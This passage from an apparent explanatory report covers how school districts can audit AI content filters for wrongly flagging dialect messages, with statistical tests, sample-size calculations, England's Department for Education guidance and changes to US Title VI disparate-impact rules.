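The district can then apply McNemar's test to each outcome. Suppose a filter wrongly flags only the dialect version in 19 of 400 harmless pairs and only the standard English version in 7. The test statistic is (19 − 7)² ÷ (19 + 7), or about 5.5. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When fewer than 25 pairs had different results, Kim and colleagues used an exact version of the test. If all the differing pairs favor the same language version, the exact test needs at least six of them to reach significance.

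### How many messages it takes

In the public records from Rori, the maths tutor on WhatsApp, the filter flagged at most about 8 messages in 10,000. Suppose that one group's rate is 8 in 10,000 and another's is 16. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, a tester would need about 29,000 messages from each group. The formula, for two separate groups with flag rates p₁ and p₂, is:

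n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The number of messages falls quickly as flags become more common.

| Flag rates to tell apart | Messages per group |
|---|---:|
| 0.08% and 0.16% | about 29,000 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |

Rori's 54,384 public messages would have fallen slightly short of the first row even if they had come equally from two dialect groups.

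These numbers leave out clustering, the resemblance between messages from the same student. If each student supplied 20 messages and the correlation between flags on the same student's messages were 0.05, the sample would have to be 1.95 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 57,000 messages per group. It is better to recruit more students and collect fewer messages from each.

Matched pairs can reduce the number needed. If every standard English message that is flagged has a dialect version that is also flagged, about 10,000 pairs are enough to detect the difference in the first row. That is still far more than students could reasonably write.

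A district therefore needs both test pairs and the supplier's logs. A few hundred message pairs on alarming subjects can show whether dialect changes a filter's decisions on messages close to the threshold. The district needs the logs to measure how often the filter flags messages in ordinary use, and speakers of the dialect have to judge which of those flags were wrong.

A small test with no flags proves little about everyday use. If none of 400 harmless messages is flagged, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, roughly nine times Rori's rate.

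### What England's standards require

England's rules for school AI products do not include such an audit. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), last updated on 19 January, sets out what suppliers should provide. It is guidance rather than law, though the department says following it could help schools meet their legal duties.

Several of its expectations are relevant to dialect. Products should detect prohibited content "across multiple languages, images, common misspellings and abbreviations" and take appropriate account of the conversation's context when moderating. When a product blocks something, it should immediately tell the student why in age-appropriate language. Suppliers should test with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users" and test new versions before release.

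The standards don't require measuring false positives, overall or by group, and they don't mention dialect. Suppliers must give schools reports on attempts to reach prohibited content, but these include no separate count of mistaken flags. The standards also require a formal complaints mechanism, but the Department for Education describes it as a way to escalate safety problems with the software, so a supplier could comply without giving students a quick way to contest a block.

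The requirement on languages and misspellings also addresses only failures to catch harm in unusual text. A supplier could do better on it by making the filter flag unusual text more readily in general. The expectation about context discourages this, but suppliers don't have to report error rates, so a school can't tell whether a supplier has struck a reasonable balance.

Under the section on mental health, products should detect distress from cues that include phrases such as "no one will help". Software that looked for that wording could miss a student who wrote "ain't nobody gonna help me". But if it treated negative language more broadly as a sign of distress, it could overreact to a dialect it understood poorly.

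The standards also refer suppliers and schools to the Equality Act 2010, which covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Dialect is not a protected characteristic, but race is, so a large enough gap in refusal rates could matter legally even if nobody intended it.

### Title VI in the United States

American federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, which is when a neutral policy affects one of these groups unequally. Those regulations could have applied to a filter that wrongly flagged Black students more often, even if nobody intended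 it to.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A final rule from the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from that department's Title VI regulations on 10 December. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed it from the Education Department's regulations and took effect on 24 July 2026. The federal government now treats Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination.

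The U.S. Department of Education argued in its announcement that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation and pushed schools into racial balancing. A law firm's summary, Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), describes a longer process in which a disparity could start an investigation, and the institution then had to show that its policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) quotes Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, as saying that intentional discrimination is harder to prove and that some investigations under the old rules found no unjustified impact.

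Lhamon's point about intent applies especially to software, because a filter can learn from its training data to penalise a dialect without anyone at the company or the school intending it.

But the old regulations would not have made such a case easy. They protected racial and national groups rather than dialects, and a racial gap can understate a dialect gap. Parents also couldn't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce those regulations. The change may have more effect on what districts check voluntarily. Ray Li, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, told Walsh and Sawchuk that districts wrote policies with disparate impact in mind even when enforcement was weak.

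Audit results could still count as evidence. The Department of Justice says data on unequal outcomes can help prove intentional discrimination, and Nixon Peabody notes the data can help an institution defend itself. Schools must still keep the records that the Education Department needs to check compliance. Some states, including California, New York and Illinois, may also hold institutions responsible for unequal effects under their own laws. The firm expects lawsuits against the July rule, partly because the department issued it without inviting public comment.

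The new position also affects which fix a district chooses. A district that set different thresholds for students of different races would risk a claim of intentional discrimination. The law is less settled on thresholds based on a message's dialect. Training a filter on more text in dialect carries less risk of such a claim, because the finished filter applies one rule to everyone.

Multilingual learners have also lost some federal guidance. The documents that the Justice and Education Departments withdrew in November included policies on protections for English learners, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026). Guidance doesn't have the force of a regulation, and Title VI still bans intentional discrimination based on national origin.
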